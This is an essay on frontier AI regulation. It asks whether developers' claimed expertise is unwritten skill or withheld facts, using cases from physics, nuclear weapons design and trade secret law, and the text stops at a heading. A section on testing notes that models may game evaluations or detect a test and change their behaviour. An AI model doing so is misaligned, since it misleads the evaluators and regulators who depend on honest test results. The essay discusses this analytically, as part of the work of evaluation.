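# Unwritten Skill and Withheld Information in AI Developers' Claims to Regulatory Expertise

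## The claim that only AI builders know enough to write the rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) refers to "a handful" of them and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments have started to write laws for these companies. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It was followed by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which target frontier developers specifically.

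One objection to this lawmaking from the start has been that people who have never built such a model know too little to write good rules for it. Heads and former heads of technology companies have said so in public, and some scholars who want regulation accept much of the objection. Outsiders may know too little because they lack a skill that comes only from doing the work, or because they lack facts that the companies have on file and don't share.

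### How a developer makes a frontier model

The work at issue centres on the training run, a computation that takes weeks or months and produces a model from data. The whole process, including the steps before and after the run, goes roughly like this.

1. The developer gathers data (text, computer code, images) and secures compute, the amount of calculation that training will use. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP; one FLOP is a single sum on two numbers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists data, compute and better algorithms as the three main ingredients of progress.
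2. In pretraining, the model works through the data and tries to predict the next token, which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, explain as a word or part of a word. Software compares each guess with the token that really follows and adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, so that the next guess comes out slightly better. Broad abilities emerge from this simple exercise, some of which nobody planned or predicted.
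3. Further training, or post-training, refines the model for particular tasks and shapes how it answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the kind they prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.
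4. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test what the model can do, including what it could do in the wrong hands. Much of this is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A poor score may mean that the model is incapable or that the tester went about it badly. The same international report warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.
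5. The developer adds safeguards, measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and then releases the model through a chat product or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights. In 2025 several companies added extra safeguards at this stage because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop weapons. Logs of use and reports of failures start to pile up from here on.

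A company may also put a model to work internally long before the public sees it, or without ever releasing it.

### Setting a rule, judging compliance, investigating a failure

A regulator does several jobs, and they call for different knowledge. To set a rule, an official has to know in advance which behaviour reduces a risk, for every company the rule covers and for models that do not exist yet. Schuett and colleagues contrast a rule, which prescribes or forbids a specific behaviour, with a principle, which states an aim and leaves the method to the company. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For AI, they give a requirement to train models with RLHF as an example of a very specific rule, and the statement that frontier systems should be safe and secure as an example of a principle. Anyone who writes the RLHF rule assumes that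 RLHF works, that it will keep working and that nothing better will replace it.

To judge compliance, the official looks at what one company has done. The company might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The official has to find the weak points in it, and can ask questions and call in an independent specialist. Schuett and colleagues think this is significantly easier than specifying the right practice from scratch, so they conclude that regulators are better placed to assess what companies do than to write detailed rules for them.

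They acknowledge that this view is an assumption, one of seven behind their recommendations, and they support it with a short argument and no measurements. A task can also be easier than another and still be hard. According to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper on the European schemes in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision, some national authorities have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI. The paper adds that the companies that build the systems may also lack the expertise to assess them, beyond immediate measures of performance. It deals with AI companies in general and not with frontier developers, who employ large testing teams. Still, building a system and assessing it are separate skills, so a company can be good at building systems but weak at assessing them.

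Investigating a failure is different again, because the investigator has to work out what has already happened. That takes logs, design documents and access to the model, plus enough expertise to know which of these to ask for. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, identifies seven advantages that AI companies hold over anyone seeking evidence from them. It lists documentation and usage logs separately from expertise, compute and infrastructure. A court order can produce the logs, but interpreting them still takes expertise.

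Schuett and colleagues' recommendations follow from this division of labour. They recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build expertise in government, so that the regime can move towards specific rules as good practice settles. Some duties can already be written as rules, such as a requirement that developers report a set list of facts about their models.

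The chapter assumes that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, since they employ many of the leading researchers, pay far more than public bodies and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models. It also assumes that the companies' incentives do not match the public interest, so it pairs freedom of method with close oversight and even suggests that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. One can therefore accept that builders know more and still reject self-regulation. The chapter also contrasts AI regulators with early American nuclear regulators, who had a head start that AI regulators lack. They knew more than the industry did because the military had developed the technology first, so they could start from detailed rules.

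### The claim in its holders' words

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a former chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made this claim most bluntly. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, he predicted that any government response would be "clumsy" because very few people in government understood the technology, and he favoured letting the industry draw up voluntary guidelines. He went further on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*, which gives the fullest text of his remarks, quotes him as saying "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and "There's no one in the government who could get it right." He did want some limits, and Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, quotes him as preferring an agreement among the key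 players against "a race to the bottom". Others in the industry saw a larger role for government, and that month Semafor contrasted Schmidt's view with that of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who wanted governments to develop policy frameworks.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a milder case about timing to the US Senate on 8 May 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell asked four executives whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, to support the development of AI standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), three said yes and Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." In a machine transcript on Coconote, he is "nervous about standards being set too early" but content for a government body to adopt standards once the industry has worked out what they should be. Altman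 did not reject all regulation. When another senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, he replied, according to Tech Brew (2025), "No, I think some policy is good." But Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that Altman had openly embraced calls for regulation two years earlier and now called proposals for vetting systems before release "disastrous".

Anthropic's statement of March 2023 gives the best account of why builders might know more, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. The company wrote that rapid progress in science and engineering is hard without "close contact with our object of study". It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that some of the gravest problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also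 stressed the "institutional knowledge" needed to get new safety research into real products quickly. These arguments concern who can do safety research. The statement does not reserve rule-writing for developers, and in it the company said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

All these statements rest on two reasons. The first is that methods change fast. Schuett and colleagues point out that for several years much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on RLHF, until newer research suggested that intervening directly on a model's internal representations might work better. A statute that had fixed the older method in 2022 would have tied companies to it. The second is that developers tend to meet problems first, because strange behaviour turns up in their own tests months before anybody outside can try the model. Government staffing widens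 this gap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States and attributes it to uncompetitive pay. It also points to research on regulatory capture, which describes firms offering regulators real expertise mixed with self-interest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar claim but reaches a different conclusion from Schmidt's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he said that those who wanted to handle AI responsibly had seen early where the technology was heading, while most policymakers saw something mundane. He granted that "regulators often lack the information needed to make the right decisions", and he thought that laws written in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Yet he now asks for mandatory testing by qualified third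 parties in four areas of risk, and for government power to block a release. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had not known in those years what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. These were open scientific questions on which developers had no advantage over outsiders.

### Skill or withheld facts

Leaving aside what nobody knows, the builders' advantage may be practical skill or withheld information. Some practical skill is tacit know-how, which people acquire through practice or personal contact rather than from a written account. Withheld information consists of facts a developer has on record but does not share with regulators or the public, such as how much compute a training run used, what the training data contained, which incidents occurred, and what a safeguard cost. Schmidt's remark that outsiders cannot "understand what is possible" could refer to either.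 An official might not understand because they lack years of experience with the work, or because the company has not shown anyone its test results.

Companies sometimes withhold information for reasons unrelated to avoiding oversight. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. Even if we fully accept that reason, outsiders lack this knowledge because the company chose not to share it. A confidential report could give an authority some of that knowledge without publishing anything.

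A legislature can order a company to hand over facts, though not unwritten skill, and legislatures have begun to do so. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes provisions in the California and New York laws that require large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's act also requires them to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. But a regulator often cannot demand the facts that show whether a law covers a company, such as its training compute, until it has shown that the law does. New York's filing requirement avoids this problem by making companies identify themselves, while California relies on the regulator to find them.

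A statute cannot compel developers to hand over a skill as it can compel them to disclose information. A government can hire people who have the skill, pay for training, or require companies to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and records. All of these take time and depend on a small pool of people whom the developers also want to employ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly treats proprietary secrecy as a barrier that disclosure can in principle remove, and the widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can grasp as one that disclosure alone does not remove.

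The right response for lawmakers therefore depends on whether outsiders mostly lack skill or facts. If they mostly lack skill, lawmakers should probably follow Schuett and colleagues' advice to set broad principles, monitor developers closely and recruit staff before anyone attempts detailed rules. If they mostly lack facts, lawmakers should first require developers to report them, and competent rules may follow sooner than the companies suggest. A developer that has withheld those facts is also in a weak position to argue against regulation on the grounds that outsiders don't know them.

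Even careful writers often mention regulators' lack of expertise and lack of information together. Schuett and colleagues combine them in one assumption, that regulators have "limited expertise and access to information". They also write that standard-setting bodies should not be the ones to discover and detail problems in training data, mainly because these bodies may lack the expertise or access to the data. A legal duty to share the data could give standard-setters access within months, but without the expertise they could read every file and still not know which ones make a model dangerous.

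## How to tell unwritten skill from withheld facts

To an outsider, an engineer who can't explain how she does something looks much like one who doesn't want to. The idea that people often can't explain their skills comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells his example of a carpenter driving in a nail. The carpenter watches the nail, while a background awareness of the hammer guides his hand. If you ask him how he corrects his swing, he may be unable to explain it, even though he isn't hiding anything.

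Polanyi had a political purpose too. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared that states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia, were destroying the freedom of science, and in 1940 he and others formed a society to defend it. If research depended on knowledge so personal that no state could possess it, only people who had done research could manage it, and officials should leave them alone. Eric Schmidt's remark that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible resembles this argument. People have used the claim to keep officials out since the 1940s, which doesn't make it false but is a reason to check it case by case.

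### Five things a visitor can learn

The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, offers a finer division, drawn from fieldwork among physicists. He counts as tacit any knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but can't set out, or haven't set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He lists five things that laboratory A can pass to laboratory B in this way:

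1. **Concealed knowledge.** A doesn't want to give away the tricks of the trade, or the journal had no room for them.
2. **Mismatched salience.** A difficult new experiment has countless variables that might matter, and A and B attend to different ones. A doesn't realise what B needs to hear, and B doesn't know what to ask.
3. **Ostensive knowledge.** A can point to something, demonstrate it or let B feel it, but words and pictures won't do.
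4. **Unrecognized knowledge.** A does something in a way that matters without noticing that it matters, and B picks up the habit.
5. **Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.** People form correct sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it. Others learn such things only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

Collins finds concealed knowledge philosophically uninteresting, because only logistics or deliberate secrecy keeps it from being shared. For a lawmaker it may be the most important kind on the list, because the laboratory that holds it could write it down. But a visitor to that laboratory picks up concealed tricks and real craft together, and may not know afterwards which made the difference. So when someone who has worked inside an AI company reports that things made sense only from the inside, the reason could be unwritten skill or access to files that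 outsiders can't read.

### What the Glasgow physicists learned about sapphire

Collins's main case concerns the quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating object loses its vibration. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because such mirrors add less noise. A group at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had reported values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire, and for about 20 years nobody elsewhere repeated the result. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried, but before the summer of 1999 none got above roughly 5×10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure, and some Western scientists doubted that figure was real.

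The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Most of the work goes into keeping energy from leaking into the thread, the clamp or the leftover air, which would make the reading too low.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tested it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions but measured a Q of only about 2×10⁷ at best. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece. After a week's work, including about 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first time this had been done in the West. A Glasgow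 physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group was easy to describe once somebody had noticed it. He halved the two and a half hours they had spent pumping air out of the chamber before each run, because most runs didn't need the best vacuum. He used a very short suspension, and fine silk thread instead of their steel piano wire. He greased the thread with lard, or by drawing it across the bridge of his nose. Braginsky and two colleagues had already recommended a film of fat in a book available in English. The book also had a drawing of a very short suspension, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take it for a schematic sketch.

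Other things were hard to describe. Too much grease let the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip, but one of the Glasgow physicists could only say that "there's a feel for what's enough". The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience from Checkhov, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted a reading.

Part of the trouble in this standard example of tacit know-how was ordinary missing information, which nobody outside Moscow had. When the Glasgow group wrote to say that the first piece of sapphire wouldn't perform, Checkhov went back to the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece had never been as good as he had told them. Checking the notebooks earlier would have prevented three weeks of wasted skilled work. The Moscow group had also done nothing to correct the impression that its crystals might be special ones grown for military use.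 Contact with the Moscow group wasn't the only way to reproduce its result, either. In July 1999 an Australian group mentioned that it had done so independently, with a tungsten wire.

Collins proposes that scientists who can't describe a skill should still report how hard it is, by giving the number of months and attempts the first success took and the number of attempts a routine success takes now. A developer could do the same for its tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. An authority that knew the developer's own testers had needed 150 attempts to succeed would know how much weight to give an outsider's failure after five.

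### Bomb designers and three young physicists

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that bomb design depends so heavily on unwritten skill that if design stopped and no new generation learned it, the bomb would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

The full study, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, guessed in 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, and many of the hardest problems had been practical engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s these designers had computer models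 with up to a million lines of code, but they still relied on judgement about which parts of the models to trust. One had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". Interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

The Soviet team copying the American bomb had a detailed diagram and description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had Fuchs himself and other Los Alamos veterans, and needed five. Missing tacit know-how explains only part of these delays, since the Soviet Union also had to create an atomic industry and the British programme struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Dennis's reading seems about right to me, though too certain. A lack of tacit know-how probably slows a weapons programme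 and makes it costlier, but doesn't stop it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the weapons designers' testimony formed part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and that a sceptic could read some of it as an elite defending its jobs. They therefore checked the designers' claims against what other countries had managed without them. AI developers' claims that their own judgement is irreplaceable should be checked in the same way.

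An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California came close to testing the question directly. In 1964 the laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb without secret help. As Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts, it chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them access only to unclassified material. When they wanted a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The physicists handed in a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

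The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that competent newcomers can get a long way on public documents. But its three participants never built their design, so they never met the casting and machining problems that delayed Los Alamos and its imitators. They also had experts to answer their questions, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi studied mostly people who built real weapons, and later ones who refined them as far as they could. They accept that designers need less judgement for bigger, cruder bombs. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article from the same year, says that nothing in their research ruled out somebody putting together a crude device reasonably quickly.

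A task therefore takes more unwritten skill when the result has to be more refined. By analogy, an official who sets a minimum standard for a safeguard should need less of this skill than an engineer trying to build the best one. The analogy also suggests a risk for governments, because the three physicists might have gone badly astray without the designers who answered their questions.

### Knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down

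Cowan, David and Foray (2000) raise a different doubt about tacit know-how in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, which they call a sceptical economist's guide to the subject. In Kimble's account, they distinguish knowledge that people have already put into words, knowledge that they could put into words but haven't, and knowledge that nobody could put into words. They set the last aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on what people could write down, arguing that whether anyone does so "will depend on the perceived costs and benefits".

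Writing down know-how can take a lot of work. Somebody has to invent a vocabulary, write the manual and keep it up to date, which is hardest in a new activity whose terms haven't settled. But a manual makes knowledge easy to copy, teach and sell. Kimble adds that rivals can imitate a firm's know-how once it has been made explicit, which matters a good deal here. Cowan and his co-authors also think observers often mistake well-learned knowledge for tacit knowledge. A research group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it any more, and a visitor concludes that there never was one.

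An unwritten detail can be small. Engineers in Iran had what they needed to make centrifuges, Carrigan (2007) writes in *Learning to build the bomb*, but many of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to upset the balance. Nobody there had known that gloves mattered, but after the failures they could explain it in one sentence. Dennis describes a similar but slower change in biology. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only for a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine for it.

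AI developers' methods change fast, which gives them an innocent reason not to write everything down. But if a law requires a company to justify its safety measures in writing, the company has a new reason to document them. Steinmueller (2022) points out in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge also moves as the technology for writing things down changes.

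Kimble doubts that anyone can draw the boundary cleanly. A pianist's reading of the score and her feel for the keys work together, so a manual that covered only one would not capture the performance. He recalls that Xerox once recorded how it thought its work should be done and ignored what staff did in practice, which turned out to be vital. A report written for a regulator could go wrong in the same way. Economists haven't settled the matter either. By 2007 their debate had apparently "reached an impasse", according to Balconi, Pozzali and Viale's *The “codification debate” revisited*. The sceptics have given outsiders good reason to ask a company whether difficulty or cost keeps it from writing a skill down, though they haven't shown that any particular skill can be written down.

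### Where trade secret law draws its line

When an employee leaves for a competitor, courts have long had to separate the employer's trade secrets from the general skill, knowledge and experience that the employee may take with her, including what she learned on the job. Without that distinction, an experienced worker could hardly change employers. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it. The European Union's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, gives employers no ground for limiting employees' use of skills and experience they acquired honestly in the normal course of their work.

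Unwritten skill and withheld facts can be hard to tell apart. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), Pennsylvania's highest court let a chemist keep using cleaning formulas he had developed for a former employer after he moved to another company, because it saw formulas he had worked out himself as part of the skill he had gained in the job. But an employee can't turn a secret into skill by memorising it. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a client list was still a trade secret even though a former employee had taken it only in his memory. Knowledge of what doesn't work is even harder to classify. A company may own the results of expensive failed experiments, but an engineer who remembers them will avoid repeating them in later jobs, and she may think of that as good judgement.

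Trade secret law decides who may use a piece of knowledge. Its categories don't match the distinction a regulator needs, because some secrets are unwritten and some skills are easy to write down. They still offer a useful clue, because an employer who sues generally has to describe the secret precisely enough for a court to separate it from ordinary skill. A developer that calls something a trade secret is therefore treating it as something it can describe, and can't easily tell a regulator that the same thing can't be put into words. These questions now arise in disputes over staff who move between AI companies.

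### Four questions

Collins, the bomb historians, the economists and the courts each provide part of a test to apply to any knowledge that a developer says outsiders lack.

When nobody can write down how to do something, the next step is to find out whether the developer's staff can still do it reliably. If they can, they have tacit know-how, as the Glasgow physicists did in judging grease. If nobody inside or outside the company can do it or explain it, it is an open scientific question.

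**Has the company written it down?** Know-how that staff could describe but haven't written down is codifiable. The training of new employees is a good place to look, because a company that starts them off with documents has already written down some of its know-how.

**Could a competent outsider use the document?** Polanyi would say that every document relies on what its reader already knows, so the outsider should be trained in the field, such as a university machine learning researcher. If she could use the document and the company hasn't shared it, the gap is withheld information. If she couldn't, as with Braginsky's remark about pork fat, she needs both the document and some tacit know-how.

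**Does the company gain by staying silent?** This affects how far to trust the company's answers to the other questions, which outsiders often can't check. It doesn't settle whether the company has unwritten skill or is withholding facts. A company that profits from secrecy may be right that its skill can't be put into words, but someone else should confirm it.

| What the answers show | Class | What could close the gap |
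|---|---|---|
| Staff can do it but can't describe it | Tacit know-how | Hiring, training, working beside the staff |
| Staff could describe it but haven't | Codifiable know-how | A request or a legal duty to write it up |
| It is on file, a competent outsider could use it, and the company hasn't shared it | Withheld information | A duty to report it |
| Nobody can do it or explain it | Open scientific question | Research |

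The data mix for Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is withheld information on every count. A data mix is the choice of training sources and the proportion of each. Anyone who knows the mix can write it down as a list with percentages, and Meta must have had it in some recorded form, because its engineers had to assemble the data. A competent outsider could use the list to check which collections of books went in. Authors sued Meta over the use of their books, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* quotes the company's explanation that its "data mixes are intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". The authors alleged that Meta also wanted to avoid scrutiny from the people whose work it had copied.

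The reasons for choosing that mix fall into several categories. If Meta kept the results of trial runs with other mixes, those are withheld information too. Arguments that the team settled in conversation and never recorded would be codifiable know-how. A researcher might also look through samples from a new source and sense, without being able to say why, that it will harm the model, which would be tacit know-how. Whether the same proportions would suit a model ten times as large may be an open scientific question until somebody trains one. A rule that made companies name their sources would need only the list of sources, but a developer's objection would have real force against a rule that prescribed the best mix, because that rule would need nearly all of this other knowledge.

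*Barriers to Evidence* lists seven advantages, including the model, its data, documentation, logs and expertise. The paper uses "documentation" to mean information that reveals design decisions and organisational knowledge, so much of a company's know-how may already be written down.

A competent reader can learn things from a developer's files that its descriptions leave out. After a court ordered the release of the source code of FST, a DNA-analysis program, an audit found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the genetic evidence. Nobody could have seen this omission from the description of the method or the documentation, and it later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Courts refused to order disclosure of the code of another DNA-analysis program, TrueAllele, in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over it. In one of them, a Californian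 court reasoned that the defence's expert already understood the method from patents and published articles. Developers who oppose AI rules tend to argue the reverse, that outsiders understand too little, but a company can use either argument to keep its files closed.

Compute and infrastructure, the remaining two entries on the list, are neither skill nor facts, and the four questions don't identify them. An authority could have every document and a staff of experts and still be unable to rerun a developer's tests because it lacked the machines. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company gave the newspaper two virtual machines to search its training data. The newspaper says it spent more than 150 hours searching. The results stored on one machine were then lost, and each side blamed the other.

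The paper argues that one kind of access can often replace another, so fuller documentation and enough computing power might partly make up for limited access to a model. In its examples, documents, logs, data, model access and machines substitute for one another, but each substitution still requires a person who knows what to look for.

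## What running large training runs teaches

People learn at least five skills by training frontier models: predicting a large run from small ones, diagnosing a run that goes wrong, eliciting a model's full ability, telling real ability from a model gaming its test, and judging which safeguards still work at scale. These skills vary widely in how well they are documented and how much an official needs them.

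### Predicting a large run from small ones

A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is too expensive to rehearse, so staff train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the big model's performance. They score each model by its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The curve often has the form L = F + A/C^b, where L is the loss, C is the compute and F is a floor that the loss never drops below, however much compute they use. Staff estimate A and b from the small runs.

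Dario Amodei worked on these trends at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' March 2025 event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, his group first measured them on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. A university could pay for runs of that size. The group then forecast that the trends would hold for models costing $100 million and more.

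Choosing small runs that behave like the big one takes judgement. Suppose developers estimate from small runs that each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the remaining loss above the floor. Four such increases would leave 41% of the original amount. If the true figure is 15%, they would leave 52%. A training setting that suits small models but not large ones could cause an error like that.

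Nearly all of this leaves a record: the settings, the scores, the curve and the forecast. Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments, announced a forecast of one run's loss before the run began. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the predicted loss as 2.252, which in the usual units means that the model gives the right token a probability of about one in ten. The finished model's loss was lower than forecast. Anybody could check the claim, but the run was small by frontier standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5,000 times as much training compute.

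Regulators need to understand these curves mainly to set rules. Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that compute thresholds rest on them. The European AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes sense only if compute roughly predicts ability. An official can use that relationship without having fitted a curve, but she must notice when it weakens. Caputo argues that it weakened once developers began to improve models by having them reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, under half the European threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other evidence.

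### Diagnosing a run that goes wrong

In 2025 Marin trained a model with 32 billion weights and saw repeated loss spikes, or jumps in the model's loss. The team had seen fewer spikes in its smaller model and publicly asked for opinions. Some people said the run was doomed, some hedged and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team carried on because the model recovered quickly each time.

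At around 70,000 steps the spikes became persistent. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team tried capping the size of each update to the weights, skipping suspicious steps, swapping the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into updates) and rebuilding the optimizer's memory of earlier updates, a repair it called "necromancy". None of this worked, so the team changed the model's architecture, adding a step that keeps certain internal numbers from growing too large.

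The skill is knowing which odd readings to ignore and what to try next. Experienced people looked at the same public charts and disagreed, so either some of them had a better feel for the problem or nobody really knew, and the charts alone aren't enough to tell which. But the episode is unusually well documented. Marin published working notes recording that a spike in update size always came before a spike in the loss, a pattern the team recognised from an earlier paper. Its model card links each phase of training to a public experiment.

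Few developers publish that much. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from a company that hosts open models, says that research reports describe only what worked and leave out the late-night debugging. Its co-author Lewis Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper, and he mentions a software bug that can spoil a run for days without anyone noticing. Somebody could write these facts down, and the playbook includes some of them.

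A regulator would need to know how to rescue a training run mostly when investigating failures, and rarely even then, because a ruined run costs the company money but harms nobody else. An investigator might have to read a training log to find out when staff first saw a dangerous behaviour, but would only need to be able to follow the log.

### Elicitation

A tester who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen starts by asking it for that help. If the model refuses or answers poorly, she rephrases the question, breaks it into steps, gives the model software tools, lets it try many times, or trains it further so that it stops refusing. She has no formula for deciding when she has tried hard enough, so she has to use her judgment.

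Testing a model leaves a record of prompts, scripts, transcripts and the number of attempts, but not of what the tester failed to think of. Amodei conceded at the Council on Foreign Relations that developers can have researchers "bash against" a model and let government institutes test it, but "there's no way to be sure" what it can do, and nobody knows until a million people have used it. Part of what looks like the developer's private skill is therefore an open scientific question.

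An official judging compliance needs elicitation more than any other skill on the list, because she has to decide whether a low score that a developer reports on a dangerous task is reassuring. She also needs knowledge that training models doesn't teach. Amodei said his company was then approaching the danger level at which a model lets an unskilled person do what would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. He thought this could raise the number of people who can do such work from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Only a virologist can judge whether a model's answer gives a novice that much help.

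### Telling real ability from a model gaming its test

A high test score can be as misleading as a low one. The model may have been trained on questions like those in the test, exploited a flaw in the scoring, or detected that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. Practitioners look for these problems by reading transcripts and comparing results from tests that should agree.

Figures in Epoch AI's essay illustrate the comparison. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method usually called distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with 1.5 billion weights that learned from R1's answers scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25% because each question has four choices. Somebody who saw only the MATH result would badly overrate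 the small model.

Private tests are another check, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that public tests understate their distance from closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also describes a flaw in its method. To keep private questions private, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look worse than it is.

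A developer that keeps scores on both public and private tests leaves a good written record. An official judging compliance would need this skill whenever a safety case relies on test results. She could hire specialists for much of it, because none of these comparisons requires having trained a model, though reading transcripts for signs that a model knew about the test probably takes practice.

### Knowing which safeguards work at scale

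Amodei's example of a hard safeguard involves someone who says she is taking a virology class at Stanford and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The model has to refuse her if she is lying but still help real students, which he called "not straightforward". Staff write a filter, try to get past it, count the dangerous requests it misses and the harmless ones it blocks, and adjust it.

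A low error rate can still produce many mistakes at scale. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand would make about two mistakes in a test of 2,000 requests, but 100,000 a day in a product that handles 100 million requests daily. A widely used product also faces more attackers, who share what works. Amodei said Anthropic monitors use for this reason, hoping that early signs of an evil use of "model six" will appear in model five.

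Error rates and records of misuse are ordinary written facts that the developer holds. Practitioners also have a sense of which safeguards will still work on the next model. That sense is harder to write down and may turn out to be wrong. A regulator would want both in order to write a detailed rule about filters, so a developer has a stronger case for objecting to such a rule than to a compute threshold. To judge compliance, the regulator could start with the error rates.

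### Where training skill and regulatory skill part

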